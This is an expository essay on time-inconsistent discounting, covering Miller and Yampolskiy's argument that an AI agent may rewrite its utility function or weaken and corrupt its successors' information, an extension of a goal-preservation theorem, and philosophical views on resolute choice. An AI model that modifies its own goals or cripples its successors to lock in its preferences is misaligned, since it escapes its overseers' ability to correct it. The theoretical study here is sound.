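| Hyperbolic, $1/(1+\text{delay})$ | 8 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.9$ | 14.4 | 24.3 | 30 | 0 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.5$ | 8 | 7.5 | 16 | 0 |

The value of binding depends on whether an agent's selves disagree, not on how impatient the agent is. The agent in the last row is impatient enough to take the 16, but binding would gain it nothing because its Monday self already wanted to take the 16.

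The hyperbolic agent would give up as much as 2 on Monday, or 6 of the 30 on Wednesday, to have its successor wait. A weak commitment may be enough, because Tuesday's agent prefers the 16 by a margin of only 1. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for taking the 16 would deter it, so the agent would never incur the penalty. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of promising a roommate \$1,000 if you don't clean your room tomorrow. Tuesday's agent would give up as much as 1 to escape the commitment and take the 16, so a commitment it can cancel for less than that is useless.

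### Later selves as other agents

Miller and Yampolskiy start from an exception Omohundro allowed to his rule of goal preservation. An agent may gain by changing its utility function if other agents then treat it better. For example, an agent vulnerable to blackmail could give itself an intrinsic dislike of giving in. If potential blackmailers can see the change, they have less reason to threaten it. Miller and Yampolskiy generalise this to any change that improves how other agents behave, as judged from the agent's present viewpoint. The later selves of a time-inconsistent agent are in some sense other agents, so it may change its utility function to influence them too.

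Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the agent could not, by definition, simply accept what its later selves will choose. A utility function includes the weights that the agent puts on different periods, and an agent that was content with other weights would already have them. This is correct, but it proves only that the agent ranks its successor's choice below its own plan. Whether the agent intervenes depends on whether it foresees that choice and on what it would have to give up to do so.

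A later paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), covers the case of outside agents. It gives three conditions that usually hold when an agent wants to change its utility function: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its utility function. In one of the paper's games, the agent promises to reward Alice if she plays nice. Alice doesn't believe the promise, because the agent would gain nothing by rewarding her once she has played nice, so she plays mean. If the agent visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, Alice can trust it, and the agent does better even by its old utility function.

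Miller and colleagues also raise a puzzle about the first condition. If the behaviour that suits the new utility function scores higher by the old one, the agent could apparently adopt that behaviour without changing the function. They reply that the best behaviour sometimes includes changing the function, for instance when a villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything the agent values unless it does. The puzzle is easier to solve for a time-inconsistent agent. On Monday, it cannot make itself wait on Tuesday just by resolving to, because Tuesday's agent will choose by its own weights unless something makes it keep the resolution.

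The comparison between successors and other agents is inexact because the third condition, that the other agent can observe the new utility function, is unnecessary for a successor. Alice must observe the function because it affects her only through what she expects, whereas a successor acts on the function its predecessor left it. The game with Alice also involves no discounting, and an agent with geometric weights would have the same reason to make its promise credible. That reason comes from other agents' expectations, which Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues excludes by assuming that the agent's observations don't depend on its modifications.

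Miller and Yampolskiy think the problem could be common. They consider a utility function that emerges unpredictably from an agent's code almost certain to be time-inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. An agent that copies human preferences could also inherit their inconsistency. But the fact that most possible ways of discounting are inconsistent is only weak evidence that a development process would produce one of them. Lattimore and Hutter note that designers most often use geometric discounting, which is time-consistent.

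Financial markets can also remove the problem when the rewards are money. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money geometrically. If Tuesday's agent could borrow at 1 per cent a day, it would choose the 30 and borrow against it, giving it about 29.7 to spend on Tuesday instead of 16. It might still change its mind about when to spend the money.

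### Two ways to change what a successor does

The direct remedy Miller and Yampolskiy propose is for the agent to rewrite its utility function so that later selves apply the weights the present self wants. Tuesday's agent would then give Tuesday a weight of $\tfrac12$ and Wednesday $\tfrac13$, as Monday's agent did, and would wait.

The agent could instead leave its successor's preferences alone and restrict what the successor can do. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce the successor's intelligence and resources, or withhold and corrupt its information. The successor might then follow the old plan voluntarily, but only if it knows what its predecessor wanted, agrees with most of it, and recognises that the predecessor was better placed to decide.

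An invented example shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose Tuesday's agent faces three buttons. One pays 16 immediately, one pays 30 on Wednesday and one pays nothing. Monday's agent has erased the labels and left a note identifying the button that pays 30. Tuesday's agent values the delayed 30 at 15 and a random choice between the other two buttons at 8, so it follows the note. If there were only the two paying buttons, it would infer that the other one paid 16 and press that. Erasing the labels works only if the successor expects to do worse by guessing than by following the note.

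Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a weakened successor may make bad decisions, and that the method fails if the successor could face too many situations for its predecessor to leave instructions for each. Strotz gave a similar explanation for why people don't precommit more often. He said they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will pay to keep options open as well as to close them.

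Uncertainty about opportunities counts against removing options, but much less against rewriting weights. Suppose that the agent will learn only on Tuesday whether the Wednesday payment is 30 or 15, and that each is equally likely. Without binding, Tuesday's agent takes the 16 in both cases. By Monday's weights, the outcomes are:

| What Monday's agent does | If Wednesday pays 30 | If Wednesday pays 15 | Average |
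|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Removes the 16 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Gives its successor Monday's weights | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Removing the 16 is worse than doing nothing. A successor with Monday's weights can still respond to the news, so it waits for the 30 but not for the 15. An agent that can rewrite itself can therefore benefit from binding its successors in more cases than a person who can only remove options or set penalties.

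### Extending the goal-preservation theorem

Everitt and colleagues proved their Theorem 16 for a single geometric factor, but the proof works for any fixed list of weights. The following derivation is original.

Let $w_1, w_2, \dots$ be non-negative weights with a finite sum. Each weight belongs to a step number, so the agent uses the same list whenever it makes an evaluation. Let $h'$ be the history $h$ extended by action $a_k$ and the percept that follows. The realistic value becomes

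$$Q_w(h\,a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[w_k\,u_1(h') + V_w^{\pi_{k+1}}(h')\right], \qquad V_w^{\pi}(h') = Q_w(h'\,\pi(h')).$$

The original formula multiplies everything after step $k$ by a factor $\gamma$, whereas here the weight $w_k$ multiplies only the utility of step $k$. Setting $w_k=\gamma^{k-1}$ gives the same ranking of actions as the original. Values remain finite because utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the weights have a finite sum.

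The proof starts with an optimal policy that never modifies itself, which Everitt and colleagues build from a policy that is optimal when self-modification is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a policy of the latter kind exists for any discount vector with a finite sum. The ability to self-modify does not change the value of the agent's actions in the world, whatever the discount weights, because neither utilities nor percepts depend on modifications.

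The induction then proceeds as before, with optimality judged by $w$. If the policy installed at step $t$ would act suboptimally after some percept, the agent would do better to reinstall its initial policy $\pi_1$, because that would raise the expected value of $V_w$ and leave the term $w_t u_1(h')$ unchanged. The original proof needed $\gamma$ to be positive so that multiplying by it would preserve the strict inequality. The new version has no such factor, because the weights are already inside $V_w$. If all the weights after some step are 0, as with a fixed lifetime, every action after that step is optimal and the theorem no longer restricts the agent.

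Goal preservation therefore depends on later selves continuing to use the same list of weights, up to a positive multiple, and does not require geometric discounting.

### Why leaving itself alone is not neutral

The theorem applies to an agent with shifting weights if we consider a single self at step $k$ and set $w=d^k$. A course of action that is optimal by $d^k$ must leave every successor acting optimally by $d^k$. But if the agent's program recalculates its weights at each step, leaving it unchanged means that successors will act on $d^{k+1}$, $d^{k+2}$ and so on. Whenever the value of binding is positive, leaving the program unchanged is not the best choice. On Monday in the example, leaving it unchanged is worth 8, while installing a policy that waits is worth 10.

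The motive that leads a consistent agent to leave its goals alone therefore leads an inconsistent one to rewrite or bind its successors. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that, for the same reason, rewrites itself to stop learning new values. The argument holds whether or not a shift in weights counts as a change of goals, because the successor's choices will be worse by the present weights either way. The shift counts under Hudson's definition of a goal, which includes the discount factor, but one could object that the goals stay the same because only the weights change and the utility function $u_1$ does not.

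The derivation keeps the original theorem's other assumptions, that the agent correctly predicts what its successors will do and can modify itself without losing anything it values. If a modification does involve a loss, measured by the agent's present weights, it is worthwhile only when the value of binding exceeds that loss. Lattimore and Hutter make a similar point about an agent that knows it will soon become short-sighted for a while, and may gain by giving something up to commit itself in advance.

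Once the agent has fixed its weights, the extended theorem applies to its successors, which make only harmless changes from then on. On this argument, the agent rewrites itself once and its goals are preserved afterward. Miller and colleagues describe a different danger, in which an agent that wants paperclips agrees to value thumbtacks too so that it can form an alliance. A powerful newcomer that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless the allies adopt its values. Agreeing is the better choice under the agent's new utility function, so the agent ends up working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could have protected itself by adding a strong aversion to any further change that would be a loss under its original function. An agent that fixes its present weights does not need this protection, because its new function ranks outcomes exactly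 as its present one does.

Other forms of binding leave the disagreement in place. A successor that faces a penalty still wants the 16 and has a reason to look for a way to avoid the penalty. Miller and Yampolskiy even consider a partly constrained successor that travels at close to the speed of light to change how much time has passed for it.

### How much there is to correct

The size of the motive depends on how far apart the discount vectors are. Lattimore and Hutter give an upper limit for a naive agent, whose successors each follow the plan that looks best at the time. They call the first self's loss regret, and it equals the value of binding at step 1. They measure the distance between two vectors by adding up the differences over the steps that both selves still have ahead of them:

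$$D(d^k,d^j)=\sum_{i=\max(k,j)}^{\infty}\left|d^k_i-d^j_i\right|.$$

Their Theorem 15 states that, with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$B_1 \le \epsilon + D(d^1,d^t)+\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}D(d^k,d^{k+1}),$$

where $t$ is the first step at which the first self's best plan has an expected value of at most $\epsilon$ still to come. Lattimore and Hutter leave out the proof for lack of space, but the reason is easy to see when the weights change only once. Since no reward exceeds 1, two selves whose vectors are a distance $D$ apart cannot differ by more than $D$ about how much better one plan is than another. If the second self prefers its own plan, that plan can be at most $D$ worse than the first self's favourite by the first self's weights.

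In the Monday example, the limit is useless at first. Measuring money in units of 30 keeps rewards between 0 and 1. Monday's and Tuesday's vectors then differ by $\tfrac12$ on Tuesday and by $\tfrac16$ on Wednesday, and Tuesday's and Wednesday's vectors differ by $\tfrac12$ on Wednesday. These differences add up to $\tfrac76$, or 35 in money, which is more than the agent could possibly lose.

Multiplying a vector by a constant changes the distances but not the agent's choices, so one can rescale the vectors before comparing them. Halving Tuesday's weights gives $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$, and giving Wednesday's self a weight of $\tfrac14$ for Wednesday removes the last difference. The total distance is now $\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, or 2.5 in money. The actual loss is 2, but if the Tuesday payment were just over 15 instead of 16, Tuesday's agent would still take it and the loss would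 be almost exactly 2.5.

Binding is worth little to an agent that is nearly consistent. Monday's agent gives Wednesday two thirds of the weight it gives Tuesday. If the ratio on Tuesday were 0.65 instead of 0.5, the two weights on Wednesday, after rescaling, would be 0.333 and 0.325. With 16 and 30 on offer, both selves would wait, so the value of binding would be 0. For any pair of payments up to 30, the limit on that value falls to 0.25, so a rewrite that cost more than this on Monday would never be worthwhile.

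Lattimore and Hutter conclude that neither rounding errors in geometric weights nor a search that stops at a fixed depth can do much harm, provided the depth is large enough. Suppose an agent discounts at $\gamma=0.9$ but looks only $H$ steps ahead. After rescaling, all its selves give step $i$ the same weight, $0.9^{\,i-1}$, and differ only in the last step they consider. Regret is then at most $2\times0.9^H$ times the most that the first self could obtain. This bound is about 70 per cent for 10 steps, 1 per cent for 50 steps and 0.005 per cent for 100 steps. With a horizon of 50 steps, an agent already doing nearly as well as possible would not accept a rewrite with a 2 per cent chance of ruining it.

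Small differences between neighbouring selves can still add up over a long life. In Theorem 16, Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss comes close to the limit. At each step the agent can stop, which starts a steady stream of rewards of almost 1 per step, or move on, which makes the eventual stream very slightly better. Each self gives no weight to the current reward and the same small weight $\delta$ to every later reward before step $t$. It therefore moves on, intending to stop at the next step. Its successor then does the same.

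With $\delta=0.01$ and $t=100$, neighbouring vectors are never more than 0.01 apart. The first self's best plan is worth about 0.98 to it, but its successors keep postponing until nearly all the rewards are gone, leaving the first self with about 0.01. Binding its successors is then worth almost as much to the first self as the whole plan, even though neighbouring selves disagree only slightly.

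## The view that an agent can plan around its successors instead

An agent that expects its later selves to disagree with it can predict what they will do and choose its own action accordingly, as a chess player does with an opponent's replies, instead of changing them. This is Strotz's consistent planning, which requires neither self-modification nor an outside commitment. The better it works, the less an agent can gain from rewriting itself.

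### Selves as players

Strotz had the right idea but made a mistake in working out what such a planner would do. Tyson's *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (2007) reports that Robert Pollak pointed out the mistake in 1968, and that papers by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) and Steven Goldman (1980) continued the debate about what counts as an equilibrium between a person's selves. *Variance strikes back* (2025) credits Pollak, Peleg and Yaari with turning the problem into a non-cooperative game between selves, in which players cannot make enforceable agreements.

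When the game has a last step, backward induction solves it. The last self has no successors to consider, so its choice is easy to predict. The second-to-last self picks the best action given that choice, and so on back to the present self.

Lattimore and Hutter state the equilibrium condition exactly. Let $V_t(\pi \mid h)$ be the value, by the weights $d^t$, of following policy $\pi$ after history $h$. A policy $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium policy if, for every step $t$ and every history $h$ that could precede it,

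$$V_t(\pi^* \mid h) \ge V_t(\tilde\pi \mid h)$$

for every policy $\tilde\pi$ that differs from $\pi^*$ only in what it does at step $t$. The condition includes histories that the agent will never reach, which rules out empty threats. A later self cannot influence an earlier one by "planning" something that it would not do when the time came.

The example has three steps, with $d^1 = [2,1,2]$ and $d^2 = [*,3,1]$, where the star marks a reward already in the past. At step 1 the agent can move down, for a reward of 4 and then nothing, or right, for a reward of 1. If it moves right, then at step 2 it can move down, for 3 and then nothing, or right again, for 1 and then 3 at step 3.

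| Course of action | Rewards | Value by $d^1$ | Value by $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Right, then down | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Right, then right | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive planner moves right because it expects 9. Its successor then moves down, and the first self gets 5. A sophisticated planner foresees this and moves down immediately to get 8. If the first self could bind its successor to move right, it would get 9.

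Binding therefore adds 4 to the naive planner's outcome, but only 1 to that of an agent that already plans around its successor. If rewriting itself would subtract 2 by its present weights, that agent would do better to leave its successor alone and take the 8.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Backward induction starts from the agent's last self, so it cannot be used if the agent lives for ever. But Lattimore and Hutter prove in Theorem 18 that at least one equilibrium policy exists for every discount matrix and environment in their framework. They assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and that the value of rewards beyond a given step approaches zero as that step gets later. The second assumption holds when each discount vector has a finite sum.

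The proof begins with shortened versions of the environment, in which all rewards stop after step $n$. Backward induction gives each version an equilibrium policy. There are only finitely many ways to act in the first few steps, so infinitely many of these policies agree on the first step, infinitely many of those also agree on the second, and so on. This yields a policy $\pi$ that, for every $k$, agrees with the equilibrium policies of infinitely many shortened versions on the first $k$ steps.

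Now suppose some self could gain by departing from $\pi$ at its own step. Because very distant rewards contribute almost nothing to that gain, the self would also gain from the same departure in a shortened game that is long enough and whose equilibrium agrees with $\pi$ for enough steps. But no self can gain by departing from an equilibrium, so $\pi$ must be an equilibrium policy in the full environment.

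### How much foresight recovers

In the three-step example, foresight recovers three quarters of what binding would gain, but in other cases it recovers nothing. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes a special case, found by Pollak, in which a person's utility is the logarithm of consumption and the naive and sophisticated plans are always the same.

Suppose a person has 66 units to spend over three days and gives the days weights 1, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac13$. With logarithmic utility, the best split is in proportion to the weights, which is 36, 18 and 12. The next day's self gives the two remaining days weights 1 and $\tfrac12$, so it divides the remaining 30 units into 20 and 10. Predicting this does not change how much the first self spends, because its successor will divide whatever is left in the same ratio. The first self would still give up about 0.3 units to have the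 original plan followed.

Foresight can even leave the first self worse off. Suppose the agent that weights rewards by $1/(1+\text{delay})$ can collect only one payment, which is 5 on Sunday, 9 on Monday, 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. A naive planner waits on Sunday and Monday, hoping for the 30, and then takes the 16 on Tuesday, which is worth 5.33 by Sunday's weights. A sophisticated planner knows that Tuesday's self would take the 16. That is worth only 8 on Monday, so Monday's self would take the 9. Because the 9 is worth only 4.5 on Sunday, the sophisticated planner takes the 5 immediately, which is less than the 5.33 that the naive planner gets.

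Binding its successors to wait until Wednesday would give Sunday's self 7.5, which is 2.17 more than the naive planner's outcome and 2.5 more than the sophisticated planner's. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, whose work Tyson discusses, call acting too early in this way "preproperation", the opposite of procrastination.

A sophisticated planner also need not behave like any agent with consistent weights. It does in the logarithmic case, where a person with fixed weights in the ratio 36 to 20 to 10 would spend the same amounts, but Lattimore and Hutter give a counterexample. Their agent starts at random in either the three-step environment above or a copy where moving right and then down pays 1 at the second move instead of 3. In the copy, the second self prefers to keep moving right, so the first self can safely move right too. The agent therefore chooses 4, 0, 0 over 1, 1,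 3 in the original and makes the opposite choice in the copy. No single list of weights can produce both choices.

### More than one equilibrium

The value of binding may also depend on which equilibrium the successors play. Lattimore and Hutter return to their agent with a two-step horizon. This agent waits forever if it is naive. The reward for stopping is $\tfrac12$ at step 1, $\tfrac23$ at step 2, $\tfrac34$ at step 3 and so on.

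A sophisticated agent waits if it expects its next self to stop, because the next payment is larger. If it expects its next self to wait, it stops, because any later payment is beyond its horizon. The selves must therefore alternate, so there are exactly two equilibria, one in which they stop at odd steps and one in which they stop at even steps. The agent receives $\tfrac12$ at step 1 in the first and $\tfrac23$ at step 2 in the second.

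By the first self's weights, $\tfrac23$ is also the most that binding could achieve. That is a gain of $\tfrac23$ over waiting forever, $\tfrac16$ over one of the two equilibria, and nothing over the other.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose the better equilibrium, because it moves first. It would wait at step 1 and leave the next self to stop. But the self at step 2 can reason the same way about the rest of the game. It would prefer the equilibrium in which the self at step 3 stops, since that gives it $\tfrac34$. If every self reasons this way, the sophisticated agent waits forever, just like the naive one.

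Waiting is therefore a gamble for the first self, which gets $\tfrac23$ if its successor stops and nothing within its horizon otherwise. Waiting is better than taking $\tfrac12$ only if the first self is more than 75 per cent confident that its successor will stop. If it is less confident, it should stop immediately, and binding is worth $\tfrac16$.

A distant end date does not settle which equilibrium to choose. Under backward induction, the first self stops if payments end after an odd-numbered step and waits if they end after an even-numbered one. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning requires a stricter solution than subgame-perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which equilibrium it is rational to choose, and regard the difficulty as another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

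In some cases, an agent may learn from experience to plan around its later selves. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) considers a naive agent that faces the same stopping problem repeatedly. In each round, it assumes that its later selves will act as they did in the round before. Its behaviour at the last step is correct from the start, and each round corrects at least one earlier step, so in a problem with $T$ periods it reaches the sophisticated strategy after at most $T-1$ rounds. The constant-horizon agent's problem has no last step, and the same procedure never converges. If every self waits in one round, every self stops in the next and waits again in the round after that.

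### The work of finding an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter's proof gives no method for finding an equilibrium policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for agents whose selves each discount geometrically, where the discount factor may differ from one step's self to the next. If the factors approach a limit at which no two really different policies tie for best, all selves after some step $T$ can use the same policy. Backward induction from $T$ then gives the earlier selves' policies.

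However, $T$ may be very large. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, even if the discount factor changes only once, so no method can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the length of its description. That description can be short even when the change is far away, since a million takes only twenty binary digits to write. The number of rounds their method needs grows with $T^2$, so a change a million steps ahead requires on the order of a trillion rounds.

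Binding avoids this work because a self that can make all its successors follow its own plan has an ordinary planning problem with a constant discount factor, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. It also does not need to know its successors' weights. A real agent therefore has a further reason to bind its successors, which the value of binding omits because it compares only rewards.

The hardness result describes the worst case. Gan and colleagues also give a method for finding approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount by deviating from the plan. The method is practical when the discount factor soon stops changing much. For agents that must also learn how their environment works, *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) says that progress on learning equilibria by reinforcement learning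 in continuous time has been very limited, and notes that almost all such methods assume time-consistent preferences.

### Resolute choice

Some philosophers think that the agent can keep to its original plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) attributes versions of this view to Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman. They hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if the payoffs stay the same. McClennen calls this resolute choice. His chapter *Connections*, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), treats the tendency to overvalue the near future, which Strotz studied, as a special case of a wider problem of inconsistency over time.

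The three-step example makes a good case for resoluteness. If the second self keeps to the plan and moves right, the first self gets 9 and the second gets 6, each measured by its own weights. In the equilibrium, they get 8 and 0. Both selves are better off if the second is resolute, and the first does not have to rewrite the second or take away any of its options.

But once the first self has moved right, the second can get 9 by moving down and only 6 by keeping to the plan. Nothing it does can change the first move. Strotz wrote that it is not rational to follow a plan merely because it was once the best, if another is better now. A sophisticated first self will expect its successor to reason this way, and so will not move right.

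Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle presents the same difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you have no reason to drink, and if you know this at midnight, you will find it hard to form the intention.

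Gauthier and McClennen reply that it is rational to deliberate in the way that best serves one's concerns, even if it sometimes doesn't recommend the best action at the time. A person gets the million by sticking to worthwhile plans rather than always doing what is best at the time, so on their view it is rational to drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory.

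Their reply works best when the later self also benefits from being resolute. In the toxin puzzle, the person who has to drink is a million dollars richer, and in the three-step example, the second self gets 6 instead of 0. But Tuesday's self does not benefit when it must choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. It faces that choice whatever Monday's self planned, and being resolute, though best for Monday's concerns, gives it 15 instead of 16.

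Bratman adds that a planner should consider how it will view its choice once the plan is over, and should normally avoid changes it will regret. This appears to support Monday's self, because by Wednesday an agent that took the 16 has nothing left to collect and may wish it had waited. However, the discounting model gives no weight to past rewards, so under that model every self would want its predecessors to have saved everything for it. An agent with a geometric factor of 0.5 would have the same regret on Wednesday, even though it preferred the 16 all along. Bratman accepts that regret is sometimes misguided, but determining when would require weights for past rewards.

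The view also faces a difficulty specific to artificial agents. The agents in Lattimore and Hutter's model choose whatever is best by their current weights, so they can't decide to be resolute. A designer could build an agent that keeps following its first plan, but that would amount to fixed-date discounting. An agent built without this disposition could acquire it only by modifying itself. Bratman's later work suggests that a plan may put rational pressure on a person to change their current preferences, but for an artificial agent that change would also be self-modification.

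Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resoluteness is necessary. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web can always browse for another second without missing the deadline. They only need to stop in time, whether or not they planned when to stop. The constant-horizon agent is in a similar position, since each extra step of waiting seems harmless but waiting forever is disastrous. But Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution requires a lasting goal that makes stopping worthwhile, and an agent that gives no weight to anything more than one step ahead lacks one.

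### Bargaining between selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie offers a different explanation of how people keep to their plans. In his account, successive selves are like parties to a long-running bargain, and each treats its own choice as a precedent. A self that gives in to temptation today expects later selves to give in on similar occasions, so it compares whole series of choices instead of single ones.

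For a hyperbolic discounter, this can reverse the decision. Suppose that the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday comes up every week. On any Tuesday, next week's 16 is worth 2 and next week's 30 is worth 3.33. If the agent considers this week and next week together, the values are:

| This week | Next week | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 16 | Takes the 16 | 18 |
| Waits | Waits | 18.33 |
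| Takes the 16 | Waits | 19.33 |
| Waits | Takes the 16 | 17 |

Waiting both times is better than giving in both times. Under geometric discounting, grouping the choices would make no difference, because each week's comparison has the same result.

One objection is that Tuesday's self would do better still by taking the 16 and leaving its successors to wait. It has no reason to keep the bargain unless its choice affects theirs. Robert Nozick's idea of symbolic utility is one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who comes to see one extra helping as standing for overeating in general, and so turns it down even though a single helping would hardly affect their weight. Symbolic utility gives the later self a reason to keep the bargain, but it does this by changing what that self values.

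The selves can also keep the bargain without any change in what they value, because an equilibrium policy may depend on the whole history. Suppose the policy is to wait every week unless the agent broke the rule the week before, in which case it takes the 16 once and then goes back to waiting. A self that breaks the rule gets 16 now but causes its successor to take the 16 as well, which is worth 18 to it in total, compared with 18.33 for keeping the rule. After a lapse, the next self is willing to impose the penalty because it gets the 16 and expects the following self to wait. No self gains by departing from the policy, so it is an equilibrium, and it gives Monday's self everything it wanted from binding Tuesday's self.

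The bargain is fragile. Taking the 16 every week is also an equilibrium, and no single self can move the others out of it. If the agent knows which Tuesday will be the last, the self on that day will take the 16. The self a week earlier then has nothing to protect by waiting, so it takes the 16 too, and by backward induction so does every earlier self. Each self would also like to treat its own Tuesday as an exception and have the rule start again next week, which is the same problem of choosing between equilibria that the constant-horizon agent faces.

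Self-modification also weakens the bargain. If a Tuesday self can rewrite its successors so that they wait, it doesn't have to wait itself to influence them. It can take the 16 and make the others wait, which is worth 19.33 to it instead of 18.33. If rewriting them lowers that value by less than 1, the bargain no longer gives it a reason to wait.

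## The view that differing preferences over time need no repair

Some writers argue that an agent whose preferences differ over time has nothing to repair. If it prefers the 30 on Monday and the 16 on Tuesday, they say, it makes no mistake on either day.

### Rational on each day

Miller and Yampolskiy accept that such an agent can be rational, although they also think it may want to modify itself. They use the economists' definition of rationality, which requires an agent to choose what it ranks highest and to have preferences that are complete (it can compare any two options), transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself). The agent meets this definition on both Monday and Tuesday. Its rankings on the two days conflict only if they are combined into one, which the definition doesn't require. Miller and Yampolskiy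 quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's life as "a succession of separate selves, which may have incompatible preferences". They think a person can disagree with their past self without either being irrational, just as two people can disagree.

This is a low bar. An agent whose discount weights changed at random every morning would also pass.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a fuller argument in *Rationality and Time* (1984), which examines the self-interest theory. This theory holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, giving equal weight to all parts of his future. Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and has no wish to be different. Offered a mild pain soon or a much worse one later, he often chooses the worse one.

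The obvious criticism of Proximus is that a pain doesn't hurt less for being further in the future. Parfit thinks this is by far the best objection, but says that a self-interest theorist can't use it. The theory allows people to care less about other people's pains, even though a pain doesn't hurt less for being someone else's either. Its defenders therefore need a separate argument that it matters who feels a pain but not when. Parfit concludes that caring less about the further future may be irrational, but that we can't be sure while we are undecided about why it would be.

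In Part Two of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit uses this argument to support a rival, the present-aim theory. According to The New York Review of Books, the theory is that it is rational to do what best achieves one's current aims, rather than the goals one may have later. Tuesday's agent acts this way when it takes the 16.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any discounting of this kind is rational. Callender (2018), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, argues that non-geometric discounting is often rational. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, grants that non-geometric discounting is permissible if any discounting is, but defends the view that all of it is irrational. On that view, geometric discounting is no more rational than hyperbolic discounting, even though it never causes preference reversals.

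### Why a rational agent may still want to change

Even if neither self is irrational, the agent may still have an incentive to bind its successors. Two rational neighbours can disagree about where to put a fence, and one may pay a lawyer to stop the other. Similarly, Monday's agent gains 2 by its own weights if Tuesday's agent waits, whether or not taking the 16 would be a mistake.

The present-aim theory even supports binding. Monday's agent aims to get the 30, and the best way to do so may be to restrain Tuesday's agent. If it is rational for Tuesday's agent to take the 16, it is just as rational for Monday's agent to prevent that.

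Parfit also separates whether an attitude is irrational from whether we have reason to change it. If an attitude is bad for us, he says, this shows at most that we should try to change it. Someone whose grief makes them unhappy may have reason to try to reduce it after a time, but the grief isn't irrational. An agent could likewise regard the shifts in its weights as rational and still have reason to eliminate them.

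### The money pump

Critics often object that a trader can exploit non-geometric discounting to take an agent's money, which they regard as a sign of irrationality. Suppose that on Thursday, an agent agrees to pay 55 on Friday in return for 100 on Saturday. On Friday, it accepts 50 immediately in return for a promise to pay 105 on Saturday. Across the two trades, it loses 5 on Friday and 5 on Saturday.

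Not every hyperbolic discounter would accept both trades. With weights of $1/(1+\text{delay})$, the agent would refuse the second, because on Friday a payment of 105 the next day counts as 52.5. An agent with the steeper weights $1/(1+2\times\text{delay})$ would accept both. On Thursday, it gives Friday a weight of $\tfrac13$ and Saturday $\tfrac15$, so the possible outcomes are:

| Trades accepted | Friday | Saturday | Value on Thursday |
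|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | −55 | +100 | +1.67 |
| Both | −5 | −5 | −2.67 |
| Second only | +50 | −105 | −4.33 |

A naive planner accepts the first trade because it expects to gain 1.67. On Friday, the second trade is worth $50 - 105 \times \tfrac13 = 15$, so the planner accepts that too.

A sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that it would accept the second trade. Suppose the trader has no money of his own and can offer the 50 only if he has first collected the 55. The agent then chooses between losing nothing and losing 2.67, so it refuses the first trade, which prevents the money pump.

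If the second offer will come anyway, refusing the first trade makes matters worse. Friday's agent will still borrow 50 and owe 105, which Thursday's agent values at −4.33, compared with −2.67 for accepting both trades. The sophisticated planner therefore accepts the first trade, knowing it will end up poorer on both days.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives a similar example. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, and on Tuesday she gives up 40 of Thursday's for 10 more on Wednesday. This leaves her with 50 on each day. Ahmed says Alice would accept both exchanges even if she foresaw them. This is true if the second offer doesn't depend on the first. If it does, she can keep 60 units on each day by refusing the first exchange.

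Foresight therefore protects an agent from some money pumps but not all. The remaining objection is that the selves can end up with an outcome they all consider worse than not trading. But this can also happen to two people who each deal with the same trader, and it doesn't show that either chose badly given what the other would do. Ahmed says only that exploitability gives "a reason" to call such preferences irrational, though he considers them certainly inefficient.

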